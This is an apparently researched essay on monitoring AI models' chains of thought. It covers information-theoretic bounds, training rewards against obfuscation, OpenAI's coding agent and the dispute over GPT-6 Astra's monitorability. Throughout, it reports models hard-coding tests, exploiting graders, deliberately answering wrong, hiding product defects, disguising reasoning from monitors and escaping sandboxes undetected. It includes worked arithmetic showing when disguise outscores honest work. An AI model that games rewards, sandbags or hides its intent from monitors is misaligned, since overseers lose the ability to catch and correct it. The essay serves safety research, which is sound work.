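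Accuracy is also a poor measure when misconduct is rare. Suppose the agent cheats in 10% of attempts. A third of its chains of thought contain a certain phrase, and it cheats in 20% of those attempts and 5% of the others. "Honest" is the best guess with or without the phrase, so reading the chain of thought doesn't improve accuracy. But an operator who reviewed only the attempts with the phrase would find two-thirds of the cheating by checking a third of the attempts.

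### Why information about the output is not enough

A monitor can learn a lot about an agent's output from its reasoning and still learn nothing about misconduct. Suppose the agent solves a task with a loop half the time and with recursion the other half, and its reasoning always states which one it will use. The reasoning then carries a full bit of information about the output. If the agent cheats equally often with both methods, that bit doesn't help a monitor detect cheating.

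Anwar and colleagues split the information accordingly:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is everything the reasoning reveals about the output. The first term on the right is the part about the attribute, and the last term is everything else, such as the choice between a loop and recursion. Neither term can be negative, so if the left side is zero, the reasoning can't help the monitor. If the left side is positive, all of it might still belong to the last term. A model that has to reason in writing to solve a task meets the necessary condition of a positive left side, but that doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reveals the attribute.

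### How a real monitor falls short

The ideal monitor in these results knows exactly how the policy turns reasoning into outputs and exactly which outputs count as misconduct. Anwar and colleagues model a real monitor as something that approximates both. It predicts the output from the reasoning, then judges the predicted output. Its accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most

√(2 · (information gap + elicitation error))

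The information gap is the average KL divergence of the policy's output distribution, given the prompt and the reasoning, from the distribution the monitor predicts. If a policy writes "apply the usual simplification" whenever it is about to hard-code the test answers, a monitor that interprets the phrase literally predicts ordinary code, so the gap is large. A developer can reduce the gap by training the monitor on the policy's reasoning paired with the outputs that followed.

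The elicitation error is the average KL divergence of the correct judgment of an output from the monitor's judgment. For example, a monitor may correctly predict that the code will return fixed answers for the listed inputs, but still accept this as a reasonable way to pass the tests. A larger monitor, more computation or a clearer definition of misconduct can reduce this error. Anwar and colleagues expect it to be the larger of the two errors for current models, which have only a limited ability to hide information in ordinary text.

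If the policy monitors itself, the information gap is zero by definition, because it predicts outputs with the same probabilities it uses to produce them. This holds even if it reasons in a private code. According to Anwar and colleagues, this explains why Stickland and Korbak (2025) found that a model trained to write encoded reasoning was its own best monitor.

The elicitation error remains, because a policy that can predict its own actions may still misjudge them. One that has learned to treat hard-coded answers as good work could predict its own cheat perfectly and fail to flag it. A persuasive excuse in the reasoning might also sway its verdict, and a policy that is concealing misbehavior might give a false one. The result also requires the monitor to use the policy's predictions, for example by sampling several of the policy's continuations from the same reasoning and examining them.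 Asking a copy of the model whether the reasoning looks suspicious doesn't guarantee that those predictions are used.

### Reasoning that came apart from the answer

Anwar and colleagues tested these ideas in three environments, each with a built-in exploit. In the coding environment, a model solved short Python problems and could see two of the three unit tests. It earned the task reward for passing those two, so it could hard-code their answers. In the mathematics environment, the grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. It earned the reward if the translation compiled, even if the translation didn't match the original statement's meaning.

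The policies were seven-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and made 16 attempts per prompt. To make the exploits easy to find, the researchers first trained the coding policy on examples of hard-coded answers, and they hinted in the mathematics prompt that negative answers would earn more. The monitor, another Qwen2.5 model of the same size, read the prompt and the reasoning but not the output.

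The table gives the share of attempts that used the exploit at the end of training, then the monitor's accuracy.

| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 96%; 92% | 99%; 32% | 85%; 16% |
| Task and monitor penalty | 72%; 28% | 97%; 6% | 98%; 1% |
| Task, monitor penalty and information reward | 12%; 89% | 1%; 94% | 26%; 51% |
| Task, monitor penalty and oracle reward | 5%; 94% | 1%; 94% | 6%; 81% |

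When trained with the task reward alone, the coding policy wrote openly about cheating. In one attempt it wrote that it had only two cases to handle and could hard-code the results. In mathematics and Lean, the reasoning usually looked like a genuine attempt, even though nothing in the reward discouraged the policy from mentioning the exploit. One mathematics policy, trained without the information reward, worked out that half of a melting snowball remained and then answered −50.

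This is obfuscation, in which misconduct continues while the signs the monitor looks for disappear. It arose here without any pressure on the reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the task reward depends only on the answer. Any negative number earned full marks regardless of the reasoning before it, so training did not reward the model for keeping its reasoning and answer connected.

Monitorability is roughly how well a monitor can predict a model's conduct from what the model shows. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can improve it early in training, but the improvement depends strongly on the training data.

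The monitor penalty made matters worse in all three environments, as it had for OpenAI's coding agent. The coding policy cheated less for about the first 400 steps, then learned to describe a general method in its reasoning while hard-coding the answers in its program. By the end, the monitor's accuracy was 28%, the same as if it had passed everything.

The choice of monitor made some difference. With a Llama monitor whose instructions described the mathematics exploit, the penalty alone prevented cheating in two of three runs. In the third, the policy evaded the monitor and used the exploit in nearly every answer.

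### A reward for informative reasoning

The information reward compares each output with all the reasoning that the policy wrote for the same prompt. For output o with its own reasoning z, the estimate is

log π(o|x,z) − log [average of π(o|x,z′) over all 16 chains of thought z′]

Suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 5% after each of the other 15 chains of thought. The average across all 16 is about 9.7%, so the estimate is log(0.80/0.097), or about 2.1 nats. If the reasoning is so bland that the output is equally likely after any of the 16, the estimate is zero. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap it.

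The calculation requires no labels or monitor. When combined with a monitor penalty, the information reward changes which strategy scores highest. An open cheat can get the information reward but incurs the penalty. A hidden cheat avoids the penalty but gets little information reward because its reasoning is bland. Honest work with specific reasoning can get the reward and avoid the penalty.

The oracle reward is a reference point. It adds 1 if the monitor's verdict matches the truth and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. In the coding environment, the monitor term also adds 1 for a pass and subtracts 1 for a flag. With both terms, every cheat earns 0, whether or not the monitor catches it, and honest work that passes earns 2. This makes honesty the best strategy, but calculating the reward requires knowing which attempts cheated, and a developer who knew that could reward genuine success directly.

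The information reward came close to the oracle reward in coding and mathematics. With the information reward, the coding policy wrote genuinely correct programs in 71% of attempts, compared with 25% under the monitor penalty alone and 79% with the oracle reward. In mathematics, 19% of answers were correct, compared with 1% under the penalty alone and 26% with the oracle reward. The results for Lean were weaker, with 23% for the information reward, less than 1% for the penalty alone and 32% for the oracle reward. Anwar and colleagues saw similar patterns in the coding environment with three other models, and in Lean with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google.

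The information reward substantially reduced cheating in these runs, but the monitor's high accuracy doesn't show that it would catch the cheating that remained. When only 12% of attempts involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 88% of the time, and the actual monitor scored 89%. In mathematics and Lean, it was less accurate than a monitor that never flags anything.

Anwar and colleagues also had a language model score, from 0 to 4, how completely the reasoning explained the output. In coding, the score rose from 1.7 under the monitor penalty to 2.6 with the information reward, and in Lean it rose from 1.0 to 2.5. In mathematics, the reasoning under the monitor penalty already scored 3.3, although 97% of the answers used the exploit. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the reasoning reveals what the monitor needs.

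In coding, the information estimate was lower when the policy openly announced its cheating (0.002 nats per token, with the task reward alone) than when it didn't (0.004, under the monitor penalty). If nearly every attempt cheats in the same way, even frank reasoning adds little to what the prompt already implies. The estimates measure information about the whole output rather than the attribute Y, so they can't be used in the accuracy bound.

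### Repairing reasoning after training

A developer may discover only after training that a model's reasoning has become uninformative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used mutual information as the objective of a separate final training stage, with no task reward, labels or monitor. Unlike the earlier method, theirs caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning, which directs training toward the rest. It also adds a term that limits how far the outputs that follow any given reasoning can move from the starting model's.

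The limit discourages the policy from making its reasoning more informative by attaching new meanings to phrases, such as always hard-coding after the word "carefully". The policy has to produce reasoning that would already have led the starting model to roughly the same output. The limit uses χ² divergence, which is related to KL divergence but penalizes large increases in probability more heavily.

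One test started from a coding policy that had learned to evade its monitor. It cheated in 86% of attempts, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. After the extra training, the policy cheated in 27% of attempts and the monitor caught 37% of the cheats. The false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%, and the share of genuinely correct programs rose from 11% to 49%.

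These figures measure detection directly, unlike the accuracy figures in the earlier experiments. A shift toward easier problems or more obvious cheats doesn't fully explain why the monitor caught more. It also caught 38% of cheats on problems where both versions of the policy cheated, and 42% of the kind of cheat that the original policy nearly always used. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change either. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded length instead, the policy wrote about as much, but the monitor caught only 4% of the cheats.

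Swapping the reasoning between the two versions showed that the code had improved mainly because the reasoning before it had changed. The original policy wrote correct programs for 48% of problems when it continued from the new policy's reasoning, compared with 12% from its own. The new policy did so for only 11% when it continued from the original's reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* calls this replacement, as opposed to revelation, where the model behaves as before but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. Both seem to have happened here, since the new policy cheated less and described more of its remaining cheats.

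Without the limit on outputs, the monitor caught 55% of the cheats, but false alarms rose to 20% and only 21% of programs were correct. Many of the other attempts were ordinary wrong answers, so high mutual information alone doesn't make a policy useful.

A second test used OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Following a method by Haskins and colleagues, the researchers trained it on documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers and then described a monitor that read its reasoning. The model learned to disguise its reasoning, although the documents contained no examples of this. When a product had a defect, the model denied it in 56% of conversations, and the monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the extra training, the model denied defects in 25% of such conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. Undetected denials therefore fell from about a third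 of these conversations to about 2%.

The method helped less when the reasoning had become too short. Developers often train models to reason briefly because every token costs money, and this can remove steps that a monitor needs. On difficult science questions, the extra training restored 56% of the lost monitorability, as scored by a language model, while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24%. Rewarding longer reasoning did about as well in this test, so the gain may come more from restoring the lost steps than from anything specific to mutual information.

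Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to a model whose reasoning had not been degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor that read unfinished reasoning then predicted more accurately whether the answer would be safe. On HarmBench, one of the three, its average accuracy across safe and unsafe answers rose from 64% to 75%, even though the reasoning became shorter.

### Information that only the policy can read

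The objective rewards I(O;Z|X), which is an upper bound on the information about any particular attribute, so raising it needn't raise the information that a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues prove that if training adds to the reasoning without removing anything, an ideal monitor can predict every attribute at least as well as before, and at least one attribute better. But training can also remove information, and the attribute that becomes easier to predict may be one that nobody needs to monitor. In Lean, the information estimate was roughly three times as high as with the task reward alone, but the monitor was right only half the time.

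A private code is the clearest example of how the total could rise without helping a monitor. The policy itself calculates how well its reasoning predicts its output, so a code that only the policy understands scores as well as plain English. The limit on outputs discourages new codes, but it wouldn't remove one that the starting model already used.

Anwar and colleagues tested this possibility by rewarding a three-billion-parameter model for solving simple equations while convincing the monitor that it would get them wrong. Without the information reward, the model left steps out of its reasoning and fooled the monitor almost every time, but it solved only about 60% of the equations. With the information reward, one of the five runs stopped fooling the monitor and solved nearly every equation in plain steps. Three left out less, but sometimes wrote mistakes into the reasoning that didn't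 carry over to the answer. The fifth had by far the highest information estimate, but it failed at the equations and produced text that the monitor couldn't follow.

That run shows that the reward can favor encoded reasoning and that a small model struggles to make it work. A possible remedy is to calculate the reward from the monitor's predictions instead of the policy's, so that the policy gets no reward for reasoning the monitor can't interpret. Anwar and colleagues leave this to later work because it makes estimation and training harder.

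Some attributes that matter to developers also fall outside the framework. In an earlier version of the paper, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to try to make it say more often when it recognized a test. Before training, 12% of its reasoning did so. That share fell to 7% with the weakest limit on outputs and rose to 23% and 28% with stronger ones. The model also became much less willing to carry out harmful requests, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had exposed existing thoughts or changed its behavior more broadly.

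### Copying the answer

A policy could earn a high information reward by writing its output into the reasoning and then repeating it. The monitor would see the output but learn nothing about how the policy arrived at it.

In the main experiments, the coding policy never copied a whole program into its reasoning. The mathematics policy stated its final answer in its reasoning 76% of the time, but a policy trained on genuine success did so 84% of the time, since working out a problem normally ends with the answer. In Lean, copying rose from zero to 53%. These copies often appeared partway through the reasoning, and the policy sometimes revised them, which suggests that it was drafting in its reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in every environment.

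These policies may not have discovered how to game the reward. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B while telling it that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of its reasoning that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, and the information estimate rose by about a quarter. Openly stated attempts to exploit the grader stayed near 1%, and the reasoning remained nearly as complete. The reward compares attempts at the same question, which limits the gain from repeating an answer. If all 16 attempts reach the same answer, each attempt's answer can be predicted from the others' reasoning too.

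### Would it work on stronger models?

Most of the policies in these experiments had between 3 and 12 billion parameters, and even GPT-OSS-120B is well behind the leading models. Larger models may be easier to monitor to begin with. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, frontier models are generally but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. But a more capable model might also be able to hide its method while still solving problems, which the small equation solver failed to do.

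Anwar and colleagues checked whether their method had made GPT-OSS-120B better at controlling its own reasoning, since a model with that skill could use it to hide things from a monitor. They told the model to follow arbitrary rules when writing its chain of thought. Adjusted for length, its compliance rate was about 6% before the extra training and between 6% and 7% afterward. They haven't established whether the method's gains survive further training or a policy that adapts to evade monitoring.

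The compute required is a further obstacle for agents. With 16 attempts per prompt, the method has to score every output after every chain of thought, which makes 256 combinations. That is manageable for a short program. But an agent alternates between reasoning and action for many steps, and each action changes what it sees next, so scoring the alternatives takes much more compute.

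## What makes readable reasoning hard to fake, and is that changing?

Disguising its reasoning can make a model worse at its task, which limits how much it can disguise. The model may need to write down the steps that would expose it, or it may lack the control to word them innocently. Tests in 2026 found both obstacles much smaller in the newest models, although neither had disappeared.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

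A language model can do only so much computation for each token it produces, a limit researchers call the model's depth. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even leading models can't solve a complex problem in one step, so they write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue from there. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this helps monitors, because if misconduct takes more steps than a model can do without writing them down, some of those steps have to appear in the chain of thought.

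A model that leaves out the reasoning steps it needs to write out succeeds less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding agent succeeds at a complicated cheat 90% of the time if it writes out a plan and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The monitor flags 90% of written plans, 5% of cheating attempts without one, and no honest work. If success scores 1 and a flag subtracts 1, cheating with a written plan averages 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and cheating without one averages 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. Honest work that passes 60% of the time averages 0.6, which is better than both. But if a later model succeeds at the same cheat 70% of the time without a written plan, cheating that way averages 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65, which is more than honest work scores.

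A model's need to reason in writing helps a monitor only if the model has to write down the incriminating steps. A coding agent may need pages of notes to understand a program but none to decide to skip its tests. Anwar and colleagues found the same gap between information about the output and information about misconduct.

Two tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show that how well a monitor detects hidden behavior depends heavily on the task. In one, OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing unrelated programming. The problems used take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor that read everything and looked for irrelevant mathematics noticed every time. In the other, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read only the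 chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors.

The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting a question wrong on purpose takes little reasoning, so Sol didn't need to write about its intentions either, but it apparently couldn't keep them out of the text.

### Whether a model can choose what it writes

Controllability is a model's ability to shape its chain of thought at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain words that the problem naturally calls for, or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is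 the share of attempts in which the reasoning follows the instruction.

OpenAI tested 13 models, and the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction. Many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the rule but continued to break it.

Larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off with size. Control fell when models reasoned for longer and during reinforcement learning on mathematics, where one open seven-billion-parameter model's score dropped by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. An automated search for better prompts also raised scores, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

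Length probably matters because a model has to follow a rule in every sentence. If it has a 99% chance of following the rule in each sentence, independently of the others, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten sentences without a slip but only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred. Necessity and low controllability therefore reinforce each other, since a task that requires long reasoning also gives the model more chances to slip.

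OpenAI describes these instructions as a stand-in for testing whether a model could hide bad goals of its own. It may be easier or harder for a model to leave a plan to cheat out of its reasoning than to leave out capital letters.

Low controllability also hinders only deliberate evasion of a monitor. Gradient training can change what a model writes even when the model has no control over it, as it did with the small coding policies in the last section. OpenAI therefore warned that direct optimization pressure could still reduce monitorability, and repeated its commitment not to apply such pressure to its frontier models' reasoning.

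### Measuring the whole property

Necessity and controllability are possible causes of monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, tries to measure monitorability itself. Reasoning can count as monitorable without being a faithful record of everything the model computed. A faithful record can also be unmonitorable, for example if it is in French and the monitor doesn't understand French.

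Testing a monitor requires knowing the right answer, and OpenAI used three ways of getting it:

- An intervention test changes something in the prompt and checks whether the model's behavior changes. In one case, OpenAI told the model that it would not be deployed if it turned out to have advanced cybersecurity knowledge. If it then answers more questions wrongly, the monitor should find the reason in its chain of thought. One model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong."
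- A process test uses problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem. When the model gets the answer right, the monitor should be able to tell which route it took.
- An outcome test uses a result that proves what happened. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have tampered with them.

The score is the share of misconduct that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it passes. In terms of error rates, this is

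(1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate)

A perfect monitor scores 1, a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that never flags anything scores 0. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because a model misbehaves more or less often. The score for the coding policy whose reasoning Anwar and colleagues repaired rises from about 0.01 before the extra training to 0.36 afterward.

Two monitors can have similar scores but differ in ways that matter to an operator. If both catch 80% of misconduct, one with a 1% false alarm rate scores 0.79 and one with a 10% rate scores 0.72. The second would give its reviewers ten times as many false alarms.

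### Longer reasoning, smaller models and harder-working monitors

OpenAI found in tests that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In the same tests, a monitor that read only the chain of thought did much better than one that read only actions and final answers, and a monitor that read everything generally did best. Results varied by topic, and monitorability was very low in one set of tests about telling users what they want to hear.

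A larger model does more computation per token, so it may be able to leave more of its reasoning unwritten. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested this with a family of models trained over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It also cost more to run, and OpenAI calls the added cost of choosing it a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

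More capable monitors also made better predictions, as did monitors that spent more time reasoning. Extra reasoning time improved predictions more when monitors could read the chain of thought than when they could see only actions. A weak monitor can therefore partly compensate for a stronger model's advantage by reasoning longer, but mainly while the stronger model's reasoning remains readable.

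OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something sketchy. The answers alone helped the monitor somewhat, but the new chains of thought that came before them helped more. The gain was largest for models that had reasoned briefly the first time.

Reinforcement learning didn't noticeably reduce monitorability in two of OpenAI's frontier training runs, and early on it made the models easier to monitor. At the end of 2025, the trends gave little cause for alarm. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data in April 2026 so that others could make the same measurements (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

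### What changed with Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested it for two abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, and OpenAI tested for actual evasion. The first two rows of the table give the institute's results, and the last two give OpenAI's.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of mathematics problems solved half the time with no written steps | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
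| Attempts in which the reasoning followed an instruction about its content | 48% | 93% |
| Deliberate errors caught by a monitor of the reasoning, when told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Long mathematics problems solved secretly without detection | None | None |

The minutes measure how long a problem would take a person, not how long the model ran. The institute cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its 30.9 minutes. Astra's controllability figures aren't comparable with the March scores, because the instructions and the length of the reasoning differed. Like earlier models, Astra had considerably less control over its reasoning when the reasoning was longer.

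Astra also wrote in a more compressed style, with more unclear phrases. People outside OpenAI usually see only a summary of the reasoning, and in the institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. An outside monitor may therefore have much less to read than OpenAI's own monitor.

Some of the evasion happened without any instruction to evade. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy computer system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought detected every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was watching, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some of the successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also read Astra's actions still caught all of them.

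Astra could lower its own monitorability score when prompted. On impossible coding tasks, the monitor caught less of Astra's cheating when OpenAI prompted the model to be less monitorable than when it prompted the model to be more monitorable. A model could in principle use this ability to mislead developers about how well their monitors work, so a good score is weaker evidence of monitorability if the model has this control.

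### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* had reported that a technique behind Astra's improved performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, runs some of a model's layers more than once for each token. This directly weakens necessity because the model can do more computation before it has to write anything. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

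OpenAI's system card for its new Astra model reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, including for monitors that read actions as well as reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI attributed the decrease to the model's greater intelligence, not to its architecture or to any pressure on its chain of thought. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*).

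OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and that OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

The drop in flags is hard to interpret, because a model that hides its misconduct better would also be flagged less. OpenAI's tests of whether Astra respects security boundaries are stronger evidence, since they measure what the model did. Mills (2026) observes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, OpenAI and its critics could both be right about Astra and still disagree about its successors.

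A developer can drop an architecture that harms monitoring, but if OpenAI is right that greater intelligence is the cause, every better model will be harder to monitor. Some critics doubted this explanation, partly because Astra's gain in unwritten reasoning was much larger than the earlier trend suggested. The institute's figures imply a more than eightfold increase over Sol, although contamination could account for some of it.

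Part of the argument was that if one developer gains from making its models less readable, others have a reason to follow. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. He had also co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper in which researchers from several rival laboratories asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. A European code of practice now directs such reports to the EU's AI Office.

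Other developers do use the technique. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (November 2026) announced a model that is small enough for a laptop and runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company advertises that the model reaches answers in fewer tokens. Using fewer tokens saves money, but it also leaves a monitor less to read.

### Two ways for disguise to get cheaper

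In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and co-authors looked for the causes of the decline at each stage of a model's development. They tracked unwritten reasoning and controllability, which they call imperfect proxies for monitorability. Unwritten reasoning improved with some changes in architecture and as models got better at predicting text (lower perplexity). Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

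This result seems to conflict with the one from March, in which more reinforcement learning meant less control. The March experiment used a small model and only mathematics, so the effect of reinforcement learning may depend on what the training rewards.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that lower perplexity and better unwritten reasoning go together, and asked every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures. Since perplexity falls as models improve in general, the correlation can't show which improvement matters, but it does suggest that ordinary progress will keep weakening necessity.

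As models get better at reasoning without writing it down, they lose less performance by leaving things out of their written reasoning. In the example of the complicated cheat, omitting the plan reduced the earlier agent's success rate from 90% to 30%, a loss of 60 percentage points. The later model's rate fell only to 70%, a loss of 20 points.

Better control over its reasoning makes it easier for an agent to alter whatever reasoning it still writes out. Suppose the agent writes its plan in several passages, words each one innocently, and still succeeds 90% of the time. The monitor flags the attempt if the wording slips in any passage. Disguise then has a higher payoff than honest work, which has a payoff of 0.6, only if the agent slips in fewer than 30% of attempts. An agent that controls each passage 48% of the time, like Sol in the institute's test, slips too often even with a single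 passage. Astra, at 93%, can disguise up to four passages and stay below the 30% limit if the slips are independent.

Each improvement also makes the other more valuable. If better unwritten reasoning shortens a plan from ten passages to four, an agent with 93% control slips in a quarter of its attempts instead of about half, and disguise becomes worthwhile. A developer can counter this by choosing a smaller model that reasons at greater length, or by raising the penalty for a flag, though false alarms limit how high the penalty can be.

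There is no known equivalent of the security margin for what a model loses by disguising its reasoning. Nobody has measured that loss in frontier models across the tasks where misconduct would matter most. The accuracy bound from the last section doesn't supply the figure either, since it describes only the reasoning a policy already produces.

### Can monitors rely on actions instead?

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) and warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. The AI Security Institute's follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that many of the relevant properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

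凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports the December figures. Without writing out steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from at most about 6 minutes for the models tested before it. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

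If reasoning becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw Astra's actions caught far more sabotage than those that read only its reasoning, and Astra almost never evaded a specialized monitor that saw both. But it sometimes kept OpenAI's regular monitoring system from raising its most urgent alert, which pages the security team.

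The institute's own results for monitors that read only actions were less encouraging. Its researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model identified only by the code name DERWENT.

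The 45% leaves out the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, so a long sequence of actions, like a long chain of thought, still seems hard to disguise.

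## What happened when models were trained against monitors of their reasoning?

Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning has reduced misconduct in some experiments, hidden it in others, and often done both at once. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether the model can earn the same reward by behaving well. If it can, the penalty mostly moves it toward honest work. If only misconduct earns the reward, the model mostly learns to keep the misconduct out of its reasoning.

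### OpenAI's coding agent

The coding agent in the first section comes from an experiment that Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published in March 2025. The agent was a reasoning model in the same class as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and it alternated between reasoning and actions such as viewing or editing files. As the monitor, the researchers used GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, with a simple prompt.

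During training, the agent discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every environment, and the cheating rate rose sharply each time. The team noticed both and fixed the bugs that allowed them, and the rate then fell sharply.

Before adding any penalty, the researchers compared a monitor that saw only the agent's actions with one that also saw its reasoning. The second was far more effective, catching almost everything the first caught and many cheats that the first missed. The agent often stated its plan outright, with phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI expected the gap to widen as agents do more complex work, since a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find by reading the code.

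The researchers then lowered the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This agent completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor caught almost none of its remaining cheating. In its reasoning before one such cheat, the agent discussed several possible causes of a bug and gave no clear sign that it was about to disable the test.

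An operator who saw only the flags would have overestimated how much the training reduced cheating. In an invented example, an agent cheats in 50 of 100 attempts and the monitor flags 45 of them. After training with the penalty, the agent cheats in 30 attempts and the monitor flags one. Flags have fallen by 98% and cheating by only 40%, while undetected cheating has risen from 5 attempts to 29. OpenAI warned that, in practice, developers would find it hard to notice when a model begins to hide its intent.

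The penalizing monitor in this experiment could read only the reasoning, because the researchers wanted to study the effect of pressure on reasoning alone. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews experiments of this kind, cites Josh Levy's objection that this made it easiest for the agent to hide its cheating. The agent had to clean up its reasoning but could leave its actions unchanged. In the first section's example, the monitor flagged a hidden cheat one time in twenty, so hidden cheats received an average reward of 0.95, compared with 0.6 for honest work. If the monitor also read the code and flagged half of those cheats, their average reward would fall to 0.5, below that of honest work.

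OpenAI agrees that the agent could hide its cheating in this way only because the monitor didn't see its actions. But showing a monitor more text doesn't always help. *Monitoring Monitorability* mentions a few cases during OpenAI's large training runs in which text in the agent's final response fooled the monitor. The text looked as if it was meant to fool a grader.

### Rewards that align, conflict or do neither

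A year later, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict when pressure on reasoning will make it less monitorable, in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. They split the total reward into two parts:

R = R(output) + R(reasoning)

Kaufmann and colleagues divide the training reward into two parts. The output reward depends only on the final output, for example on whether the code passes its tests. The reasoning reward depends only on the text of the chain of thought, as OpenAI's monitor penalty did. Because a good result requires the right steps, the output reward shapes the computation that the model carries out while it reasons, whereas the reasoning reward shapes only the words. The researchers assume that the model's reasoning shows its critical steps at the start of training, and they ask whether the two rewards create an incentive to stop showing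 them.

The rewards conflict when reasoning text that scores well can't describe the computation needed to earn the output reward. The coding agent faces this conflict when it can pass the tests only by cheating and the monitor penalizes any mention of cheating. To earn both rewards, it has to cheat without saying so in its reasoning.

They are orthogonal if some text scores well and still describes that computation. For example, if the developer rewards reasoning in capital letters, the agent can write in capitals that it is about to cheat, so its reasoning is as informative to a monitor as before.

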